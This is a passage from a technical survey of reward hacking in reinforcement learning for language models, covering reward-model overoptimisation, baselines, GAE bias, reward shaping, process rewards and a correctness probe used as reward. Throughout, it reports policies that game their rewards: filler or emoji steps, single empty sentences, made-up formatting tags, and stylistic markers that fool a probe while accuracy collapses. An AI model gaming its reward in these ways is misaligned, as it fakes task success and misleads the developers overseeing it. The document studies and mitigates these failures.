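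Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much refreshing would help with language models. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Going from one round to four adds about 1.4βd, and going from four to eight adds another 0.7βd. Refreshing reduces only the loss associated with β, not the ordinary noise reflected in α. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

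*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later ran such rounds with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold one, but it never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, but it left less room for optimisation because the policy lost what it had learned in earlier rounds.

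Developers can also update a reward model without buying new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it several times on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy is more likely to write. The reward model then fits best on the kinds of answers the policy now tends to write. In the paper's experiments, the policy kept improving after standard PPO had stagnated. The paper also argues that unlimited data from the original policy would not guarantee the best final policy. Reweighting cannot supply a judgement on a kind of answer that is missing from the data.

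### Gradient regularisation

Another approach leaves the reward model fixed and steers the policy towards answers that the reward model scores accurately. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that reward hacking often exploits a sharp peak in the predicted reward. If adding a few brackets to an answer raises its score sharply but hardly changes its real quality, at least one of the two scores must be wrong. Such errors are less common where the predicted reward is flat, meaning that similar answers get similar scores.

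Their method maximises

J(θ) − γ ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where J is the expected predicted reward, ‖∇J‖ is the length of its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The training program computes the ordinary policy gradient, takes a small trial step along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference shows how to make the gradient smaller. None of this differentiates the reward model. In one set-up the extra calculation lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

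Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with small Qwen 2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm columns show how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer on general instructions. The GSM8K columns show true accuracy after training on scores from another language model, which was given the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5.

| Training | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
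|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger GSM8K policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies add extra brackets and made-up formatting tags, which fooled the judge even though the judge had the correct answer. The gradient norm increased as the hacking began, so it might also serve as a warning sign.

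These results qualify Gao and colleagues' finding about the KL penalty. Every AlpacaFarm run stopped early based on its win rate, but runs with a KL penalty still did better than runs without one, so the penalty had a benefit beyond that of early stopping. The two studies used different models, tasks and training settings, and the experiments do not show which difference mattered.

The form of the KL penalty matters too. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model on a summarisation task rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening an ordinary KL penalty did not produce as high a win rate. During these runs, the reward model's error on the policy's current answers fell together with the length of the gradient, as the theory predicts. But replacing the reference model did not help the strongest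 model they tested on this task, whose win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%.

The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed variation, which does not describe text. It also covers only sharp errors, so gradient regularisation may not correct a broad, gentle slope in the wrong direction, such as a reward model's steady preference for longer answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a region that is flat but wrong, although they did not observe this. The AlpacaFarm evaluation is also weakened by using the same model to judge the results and to supply the preferences for training the reward models.

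### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

A reward model can contain many errors that never affect training. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on the true reward during policy-gradient training:

| Error in the predicted reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: can lead to reward hacking |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: can slow or stall training |
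| A wrong score stays below the policy's initial average | Harmless, unless the answer is the best one |
| The answer is very unlikely under the initial policy | Harmless |
| A common, mediocre answer gets a low score | Helpful: can speed up training |

The rewards from one of their simulations can illustrate how an error can help: 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for bad ones. If these start with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 69%, the average reward is −0.44. Multiplying each answer's probability by its advantage gives a push of 0.014 on the best answer and 0.372 on the mediocre one, about 26 times as much. The policy moves to the mediocre answer, and once it gives little else, the gradient almost vanishes.

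If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1 too, the average reward falls to −0.98. The push on the best answer is then 0.020 and the push on the mediocre one is slightly negative, so training moves the policy directly toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues proved that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

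The same error would damage best-of-n. With four samples, the best answer appears in only about 4% of groups. In the others, the faulty reward model scores mediocre and bad answers the same, so the choice between them is random. Early training reinforces an exploit with a 1% starting probability only weakly, but best-of-n chooses it in 63% of cases at n = 100. A developer therefore cannot judge a reward model without knowing whether it will be used to train or to choose answers.

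Shang and colleagues' main version of ranking accuracy ignores a mistake if every inferior answer scores below the policy's own average. They tested it by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between this measure and the gains in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

They also used exact verifiers to test the danger of rewarding mediocre answers. A model with 1.7 billion parameters had to satisfy two formatting rules in each answer. One reward gave half a point for each rule satisfied, and a stricter one gave a point only for satisfying both. When one rule was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that rule, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. In some of these cases, though, the model learned both rules quickly with partial credit and failed under the stricter reward. When the rules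 were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

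## Value predictors as baselines and as step-by-step rewards

Developers who train a language model on mathematics usually have a verifier for the final answer. Many also use a learned value predictor, because the final result does not show which steps of a long solution helped. Partway through a solution, the predictor estimates how likely the final answer is to be correct. Training can subtract this estimate from the reward as a baseline, or use it as a reward for each step. A wrong estimate makes training noisier if it is used as a baseline, but the policy can exploit it if it is used as a reward.

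### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

With a baseline b, a policy-gradient method multiplies ∇log π(y) by r(y) − b instead of r(y). This changes the average update by −E[b ∇log π(y)]. If b is the same whichever answer the policy samples, it can move outside the sum:

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇ Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

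Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half the time, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the correct answer's logit is 0.5 after a correct answer and −0.5 after a wrong one. Three baselines give these updates:

| Baseline | Update after a correct answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
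| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.00 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A baseline of 0.5, the true average reward, removes all the noise in this example. With an absurd baseline of 5, the average update is still correct, but training would need 81 times as many samples as with no baseline to estimate it equally well. Even an accurate baseline can add noise. If the policy were right 80% of the time, subtracting the average reward of 0.8 would triple the update's standard deviation, from 0.08 with no baseline to 0.24.

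A critic can supply a different baseline for every token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) proved in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that this adds no bias if each baseline depends only on what came before its action. For text, that means the prompt and the tokens already written.

### When the baseline depends on the answer

A predictor that scores the sampled answer gives a different number for each answer, so its score cannot move outside the sum. If v(y) is the score, the average update becomes

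E[(r(y) − v(y)) ∇log π(y)],

which is the update for training on the reward r − v. A correct answer with a score of 0.9 then earns 0.1, while a correct answer with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. The developer wanted less noise, but the policy now learns to write correct answers that the predictor scores as wrong. With a perfect predictor, r − v would be zero for every answer and the policy would learn nothing.

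The Countdown probe would have this problem if used as a baseline, because it takes its reading after the policy has finished reasoning. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not test that use.

In principle, a developer can subtract v(y) and then add its average effect, E[v(y) ∇log π(y)], back to the update. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined the code of published methods with action-dependent baselines. It found that implementation details had introduced bias, and attributed the methods' reported gains to that bias.

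### Leave-one-out baselines

A group's average reward also depends slightly on the sampled answer, because the group includes that answer. A leave-one-out baseline uses only the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the other three rewards average 1/3 for each correct answer and 2/3 for each wrong one. The advantages are +0.67 and −0.67, instead of the +0.5 and −0.5 that the group average gives.

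*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that the two versions differ only by a constant factor, N/(N − 1) for N answers. In a group of four, using the plain group average shrinks the average update by a quarter but does not change its direction.

Kool and colleagues proposed this baseline in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language models. The resulting algorithm, RLOO, is still in use. For example, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) uses it to train a model that solves mathematics problems using tools.

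When an answer affects the rewards of the others in its group, a valid baseline must leave out the answer's own reward and recompute the other rewards as if the answer did not exist. This applies to *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), where an answer's reward depends partly on how similar it is to the rest of its group.

RLOO has no critic, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage, as Lambert notes. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour as much as the useful steps.

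### How a critic's errors re-enter

PPO usually gives each token its own advantage through generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analysed. It starts from the critic's error at each step,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V is the critic's estimate and r_t is the reward at that step. It then combines the errors that follow:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

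The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, leaving the rewards that actually followed minus V(s_t), so the critic is only a baseline. At λ = 0, only δ_t remains. A mathematics verifier gives no reward until the end, so each earlier token's advantage is then just the change in the critic's estimate, V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V(s_{t+1}) depends on the token itself. This is bootstrapping, the use of later estimates in place of actual results.

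Suppose a critic correctly estimates a 50% chance of success, then raises its estimate to 90% after a token that actually lowers the chance to 30%. With γ = 1 and λ = 1, the token's average advantage is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training discourages it. At λ = 0, the advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so training encourages it. At λ = 0.95, the sign of the average advantage depends on how long the critic's mistake lasts. If the result arrives at the next token, the average advantage is −0.17. If the critic stays at 90% for 100 tokens, the final result has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the advantage stays close to +0.4.

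Developers accept this risk because a lower λ reduces noise. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues considered bias a more serious problem than noise, because more samples do not remove it. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that simulated robots learned faster at first with lower values of λ but performed better in the end with higher values.

The bias can ruin training on long solutions. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, followed the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model and setting λ to 0.95. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give lower scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimate therefore rose as an answer grew, and each rise added to the advantages of the tokens before it. Earlier tokens had more rises ahead of them, so training favoured them over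 later ones. The answers became much shorter, and accuracy fell on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on the actual results of a fixed policy's answers. During the main training, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and kept λ = 0.95 for the policy. The two changes together raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0. Yuan and colleagues argued that using two values of λ adds no bias of its own, but with λ = 0.95 any remaining errors in the critic can still affect the policy. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes.

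Unlike in DDPG and TD3, the critic's errors reach the policy purely as numbers in the advantage.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate progress. If these are poorly designed, an agent can collect them without completing the task. For example, a robot that earns a point for each step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping back can earn points forever by walking back and forth.

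Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the best policy if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

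The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the policy cannot affect. For example, with γ = 1 and potentials of 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and finally 0, the extra rewards are +0.4, −0.5 and −0.4. They total −0.5, as they would for any other route from the same start. If the final potential is not zero, the policy gains by ending in a state whose potential is too high.

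Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later showed which changes are safe in a given task.

The extra rewards from any step t onwards add up to −Φ(s_t), so shaping with full returns is the same as subtracting a baseline. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues showed that GAE is this kind of shaping with Φ = V, followed by an extra discount of λ per step. When λ is below 1, the potentials no longer cancel, so the critic's errors remain.

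### Paying for every step

When a developer adds up a process reward model's scores, each step earns its full score, so the policy gains by adding filler. Ten steps scored at 0.9 earn 9, while three earn 2.7. Potential-based shaping would instead reward each step by the change in score.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed reward hacking in a small Qwen2 model trained by PPO on mathematics problems. The reward was five points for a correct answer plus the score of each step, so six filler steps scoring 0.9 each added more reward than a correct answer. The policy learned to write more and more short steps, some containing only a single word or an emoji. One solution received 146 points, and even its steps that scored only 0.12 added to that total.

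They tried two fixes. Clipping replaces each score q with min(q − η, 0) for some threshold η, so no reward is positive. With η = 0.8, a step scored 0.9 gets 0 and a step scored 0.5 gets −0.3. Differencing, which they call Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, counting the last step's score as 0. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 before the last step become rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's own score, so adding filler steps after it doesn't raise the total.

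Delta's rewards telescope, but each is the earlier score minus the later one, the reverse of potential-based shaping. The guarantee of Ng and colleagues therefore doesn't apply, and a step is still credited with its own score even if that score is wrong.

The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
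| Correct final answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Plus summed step scores, after one of five passes | 11.2% |
| Plus clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Plus differenced scores | 30.7% |
| Plus clipped and differenced scores | 31.4% |

The repairs prevented the collapse but improved on the verifier alone by less than one percentage point. The differences were similarly small on five other models, one of which did slightly worse than with the verifier alone.

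### Taking the minimum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURE, a method that values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Each step up to and including that one gets the lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero. Adding a good step can't raise the minimum, so padding a solution with filler doesn't increase its value.

The experiments used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, which averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25 and the average fell to about 30%. With the minimum score instead of the sum, process rewards alone reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a verifier alone. But the policy still began to exploit the process reward model at training step 270. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version, so it does not reflect the later decline.

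Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems made training more stable and raised the average score to 53.3%, five points above the verifier's. Most of that lead came from a single benchmark, where the score was 82.5% compared with the verifier's 60%. The combination also did best on two other starting models, beating the next-best reward by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits:

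- With summed scores, the policy wrote only introductory thinking, which scored well, and never attempted the solution.
- With an unsuitable baseline, it put its whole answer into one very long step.
- With process rewards alone, it wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

The one-step exploit came from a baseline whose total depended on the number of steps in the answer. Training subtracted the other answers' average reward per step from every step. If that average was 0.1, a one-step answer lost 0.1 and a ten-step answer lost 1, so the policy could reduce the deduction by using fewer steps. The "Thank you" exploit worked because the process reward model scored each step without information about whether anything would follow.

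Exact checks did not prevent every failure. In one run that combined a verifier with doubled process rewards, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the correct answer. The verifier accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Short answers that contain no mistakes

Other ways of combining step scores also remove the reward for filler. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses the proportion of steps that match a reference solution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives each step the logarithm of its probability of being correct, which is never positive. The table applies several rules, including clipping with η = 0.8, to an empty introductory sentence that a hypothetical process reward model scores 0.99.

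| Rule | Three steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.9 | One empty sentence at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 9.0 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.32 | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Sum after clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plain sum rewards filler. But the average, the minimum and the logarithms all give the empty sentence a higher reward than a real solution, and clipping gives the two the same reward.

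In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that learned to do this. They used GRPO to train a small language model on AIME problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. When the reward was the minimum of the step scores, the policy solved none of the problems but reached a perfect score within 100 updates by answering only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

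Training with a different process reward model, using the last step's score as the reward, led to long but flawed solutions. The predicted reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out why, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. On new problems, rewording lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472, while the original policy scored 0.246. They therefore attributed 43% of the gain over the original policy to style. The other 57% need not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy hardly changed.

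These problems were very hard for a model of this size, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. Cheng and colleagues used stronger models and easier problems, which may be why their policies improved before exploiting the reward.

### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step by how much it raises the chance that a separate policy, called the prover, will reach the correct answer. If the prover would succeed 30% of the time before a step and 50% after it, the step earns 0.2. A step that only restates the question earns about zero. When they instead rewarded each step with a strong prover's chance of success after it, the policy being trained learned to write only rephrasings of the question.

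The policy is not useful as its own prover, because policy-gradient training already accounts for how each step changes the policy's own chance of success. A very strong prover also gives little information, since it can succeed after almost any step. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 5% to 20%, and the prover succeeds if any of K attempts by the policy does. The step's reward, which is the increase in the prover's chance of success, is 0.40 at K = 4 but only about 0.001 at K = 128.

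Setlur and colleagues trained with the progress reward added to the outcome reward, which is given for a correct answer. They report over 7% higher accuracy than with the outcome reward alone, and about six times faster learning per sample. A prover with two billion parameters worked best, even for training a policy with nine billion.

Progress is the change in a potential Φ, the prover's chance of success. If each step also received credit for all later progress, the terms would telescope to the final result minus a baseline, and the average update would keep its direction. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress. This can speed up learning but removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, much as setting λ to 0 does in GAE.

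### Process rewards since 2025

Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Published systems from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much they use value predictors. RLOO and GRPO use none for the baseline, while VAPO keeps a critic and adds measures to reduce its bias. According to Lambert, many developers who train on verifiable rewards have also dropped the KL penalty, which removes one limit on how far a policy can move towards an exploit.

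Some researchers still combine process rewards with checks of the final answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* tests weighted sums of the two, with process-reward weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. In any such sum, a response with a wrong final answer can still earn the process reward.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method that gives a process reward for good reasoning only if the program works when run. An empty introduction would therefore earn no process reward if the program failed. But if the process reward model gives filler high scores, the policy can still increase its reward by adding filler to a working solution.

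## One correctness probe put to six uses

Yeung and Ramaswamy considered six uses of the Countdown probe: choosing among finished answers, steering the model, serving as the only reward, multiplying the verifier's reward, selecting rollouts for training, and supplying a baseline. They concluded that, in general, the less gradient access the policy has to the probe's score, the better the outcome. Their student report, dated June 2026, covers one task and mostly one small model, but the task has an exact verifier, so the probe's score can be compared with true accuracy throughout training.

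### The model, the task and the probe

The main experiments used a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, that someone else had fine-tuned on worked Countdown solutions. Each problem consisted of three or four small integers and a target. The verifier awarded 1 point for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 for anything else. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained the fine-tuned model on these points for 100 RLOO updates, which raised its accuracy on a 50-problem test from 28.6% to 53.5%.

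They then generated 500 new problems, dropped 94 that overlapped with the training data, and sampled 16 solutions to each of the rest. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's held-out AUROC was 0.91 on the fine-tuned model and 0.98 on the verifier-trained policy. A similar probe at random positions in the reasoning reached only 0.56. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.97 at the end of the reasoning, but they did not train that model on the probe's score.

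During evaluation, the half-billion-parameter model often wrote several answers in one output because of a mismatch in the end-of-text marker. In 490 outputs, the first answer was correct and the final one was wrong. A probe applied at the start of each answer had an average score of 0.86 for the correct answer and 0.15 for the wrong one. The probe seems to estimate whether the answer the model is about to write is correct, and there was no sign that the model still treated its earlier answer as the right one.

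### Choosing answers and abstaining

With one sample per problem, the verifier-trained policy solved 54.9% of the held-out problems. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 16 raised this to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 percentage points. Sampling until an answer scored above 0.95, with a limit of 16 samples, solved 67.5% and used an average of 6.3 samples. For a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, choosing among 16 answers gained 8.6 points.

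The probe also worked well for abstaining, where the policy answers only if the probe's score is high enough. With a threshold of 0.86, the policy answered about half the time and was right in 98% of those cases.

None of these uses changed the policy's weights. The conditions also suited the probe, because the answers came from the policy that had supplied the probe's training data, and 16 samples allow only a limited search. The experiment does not show whether accuracy would have held up with 1,000 samples.

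### The probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the only reward, starting training from either the verifier-trained policy or the fine-tuned model. The verifier still scored the solutions, but its scores did not affect training.

| Update | Probe score, verifier-trained start | Verifier, same run | Probe score, fine-tuned start | Verifier, same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
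| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

When training started from the verifier-trained policy, the verifier's figure barely moved for the first 20 updates, then fell steeply as the probe's score approached 1. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the two measures diverged almost immediately. The probe was trained on the verifier-trained policy's activations, so it was less reliable on the fine-tuned model from the beginning.

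The report labels the verifier's figures as accuracy, but they may be average scores that include the 0.1 points for wrong answers. In a separate evaluation of the run from the fine-tuned start, 7.3% of first answers were correct. If every other answer earned 0.1, the average score would be 0.073 + 0.927 × 0.1 = 0.166, which matches the final entry in the log. The share of first answers that were correct fell from 29.0% to 7.3% in this run and from 55.0% to 23.6% in the other.

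The report calls the model the probe ran on "frozen", but each round of training replaced it with the latest policy. The probe's own weights stayed fixed, but some of the rise to 0.99 may come from drift in the model's representations rather than from changes in what the policy wrote. Running the probe on the original model to score the final solutions would separate the two causes.

### How the policy raised its score

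To find out what the policy had learned, Yeung and Ramaswamy looked for seven stylistic markers in each solution. These included "let me", "step by step", numbered steps, and claims such as "verified" or "this works". The table compares the verifier-trained policy with the final policy from the run that started from the fine-tuned model.

| Measure | Trained on the verifier | Trained on the probe |
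|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Average number of markers | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Solutions with at least three markers | 15.1% | 100% |
| Wrong solutions with at least three markers | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

In the probe's training data, solutions in this structured style were more often correct. The data included few correct solutions in a plain style and few wrong ones in the structured style, so it did little to train the probe to separate style from arithmetic. Once the probe's score became the reward, the policy could raise it by using the structured style in every solution. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, the policy wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84.

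The fall in the correlation is partly automatic, because a feature that appears in nearly every solution can no longer distinguish the correct ones. Wrong solutions also acquired the markers while the average probe score rose to 0.99, which is more telling but doesn't prove that the markers caused the high scores. Rewording the solutions and rescoring them, as Tiwari and colleagues did, would test this. The comparison is also imperfect because the probe-trained policy started from the fine-tuned model, which may already have used more of these phrases than the verifier-trained policy did.

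Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training a probe on solutions rewritten in neutral prose, or on a set that balances style across correct and incorrect solutions. They did not test whether such a probe would still be accurate, or whether a policy would exploit some other feature.

### Steering along the probe's direction

A probe can predict correctness from a direction in the activations that has no influence on the model's answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested this by changing the activations at the end of the reasoning and letting the model continue. If h is the activation vector, m the average length of such vectors, and v a vector of length 1 in the probe's direction, the change is

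h → h + α m v,

where α sets the size of the push. For comparison, they pushed equally far in a random direction. They ran the test on about 100 solutions from the verifier-trained policy, then repeated it after that policy had trained on the probe's score.

| α | Before, probe direction | Before, random direction | After, probe direction | After, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | – | 23.7% | – |
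| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Before training on the probe, pushing along the probe's direction had no consistent effect. After training, a push with α = 1 gave an accuracy 8.3 points higher than the random push, a larger advantage than any setting had given before training. The report concludes that training turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controlled it.

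The control used a second direction that predicted correctness but that training had not rewarded. It came from a probe placed on expressions of confidence in the reasoning and was nearly perpendicular to the rewarded direction. On the same policy with α = 1, accuracy was 24.2% when pushing along this direction and 25.8% when pushing along a random one. If training had made every direction related to correctness causal, this one should have had an effect too.

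The results are too noisy to support a strong conclusion. With about 100 solutions, each accuracy has a standard error of four or five points. The push along the probe's direction raised accuracy only from 23.7% to 25.3%, which is one or two more correct answers. Most of the 8.3-point difference comes from the random push, which lowered accuracy to 17.0%. In the control experiment, a random push of the same size on the same policy gave 25.8%. The two random results differ by 8.8 points, which is more than the claimed effect. At α = 2, the effect had the opposite sign.

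Accuracy may also have been the wrong measure. Training had rewarded a high probe score, so a direction that gained control over the output would more plausibly affect the style of the text than the arithmetic. Pushing along the direction earlier, during the reasoning, could show whether the number of markers rises.

### Multiplying the probe by the verifier

A developer who has both a probe and a verifier can multiply the two scores and use the result as the reward. A wrong Countdown equation then earns at most 0.1, however high its probe score. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained the fine-tuned model on this reward for 100 updates. Accuracy did not collapse, and on 500 problems 61.1% of first answers were correct, compared with 58.3% after the same amount of training on the verifier alone.

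The gain of 2.8 points may be due to chance. It looks highly significant if all 8,000 sampled solutions are treated as independent, but they aren't, because the 16 solutions to each problem share that problem's difficulty. A more cautious test, using only one solution per problem, gave a p-value of about 0.18 but discarded most of the data. Comparing each problem's success rate under the two policies would use all the data.

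Other developers also multiply scores in a similar way, because adding them lets an agent make up for wrong answers with points for good behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned separate points for correct answers and for good behaviour. After about 1,300 steps, its total reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The book argues that changing the weights would only move the problem elsewhere, and recommends rewarding good behaviour only when the answer is correct.

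*HaPRL* (2026) applies this rule to an agent that searches for information about images. The reward is a judge model's score for the final answer, either 1 or 0, multiplied by a score for the quality of the search. When every answer in a group is correct, the judge's score alone would give them all the same reward, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Multiplying by the search score gives higher rewards to the answers with better searches.

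The Countdown version has a weakness that a judge that scores only 0 or 1 avoids. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong but readable, and their probe scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The products are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. RLOO would give the first answer an advantage of only 0.08. The original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, would give it an advantage of 1.7, as large as a correct answer gets when the other three are wrong.

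Even when the verifier gives only 0 or 1, multiplying its output by the probe score can favour a less accurate policy. The expected reward is the share of correct answers times their average probe score. A policy that is right 80% of the time, with an average probe score of 0.7 on its correct answers, has an expected reward of 0.56. A policy that is right only 60% of the time but always writes in the style the probe favours might average 0.99 on its correct answers, for an expected reward of 0.594. The report describes the exploit as structurally blocked, which is true for individual wrong answers, since they get zero reward, but a policy can still gain by giving up some accuracy for higher probe scores. The incentive to do so was probably weak in the Countdown run, where an accurate probe would already give most correct answers a high score.

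A threshold weakens the incentive further, because a policy gains nothing from improving its score once it has passed. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) uses one to discourage padding, defined as reasoning that continues after the model could have given the correct answer. A probe estimates how much of a solution is padding. The solution keeps its verifier reward if the average estimate is below the threshold; otherwise, its reward is zero and the policy does not learn from it.

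The probe ran on a frozen copy of the original model. On a programming benchmark, the share of solutions that the probe flagged fell from 27% to 8%. A separate language model without access to the probe's scores rated 73% of the solutions free of padding, compared with 49% after ordinary training. Parekh and Goyal also labelled new solutions during and after training, and the probe still separated the two kinds perfectly.

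Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.8% to 83.0%, but the final policy solved 18.3% of the programming problems instead of 21.4%, a difference of four problems out of 131. The experiment shows that a probe in the reward need not lead to an exploit when a verifier must also approve the answer, but it differed from the Countdown design in several ways.

### Keeping the best four of eight

In another Countdown run, the policy generated eight solutions to each problem, and the update used only the four with the highest probe scores, with rewards from the verifier. After 100 updates starting from the fine-tuned model, 59.8% of first answers were correct, compared with 58.3% after training with the verifier alone. The 1.5-point gain was not significant on the cautious test either.

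This selection also helps the policy learn to avoid wrong answers that the probe overrates, because those answers are likely to be among the four and the verifier gives them a low reward. A fresh trial corrects a robot's critic in a similar way, but here the correction changes the policy, not the probe. The selection drops wrong answers that the probe scores correctly, so the update never discourages them.

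An accurate probe can also remove too many wrong answers. If five of the eight answers are correct and the probe ranks them all above the wrong ones, the four it keeps are all correct. If the baseline comes from those four alone, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

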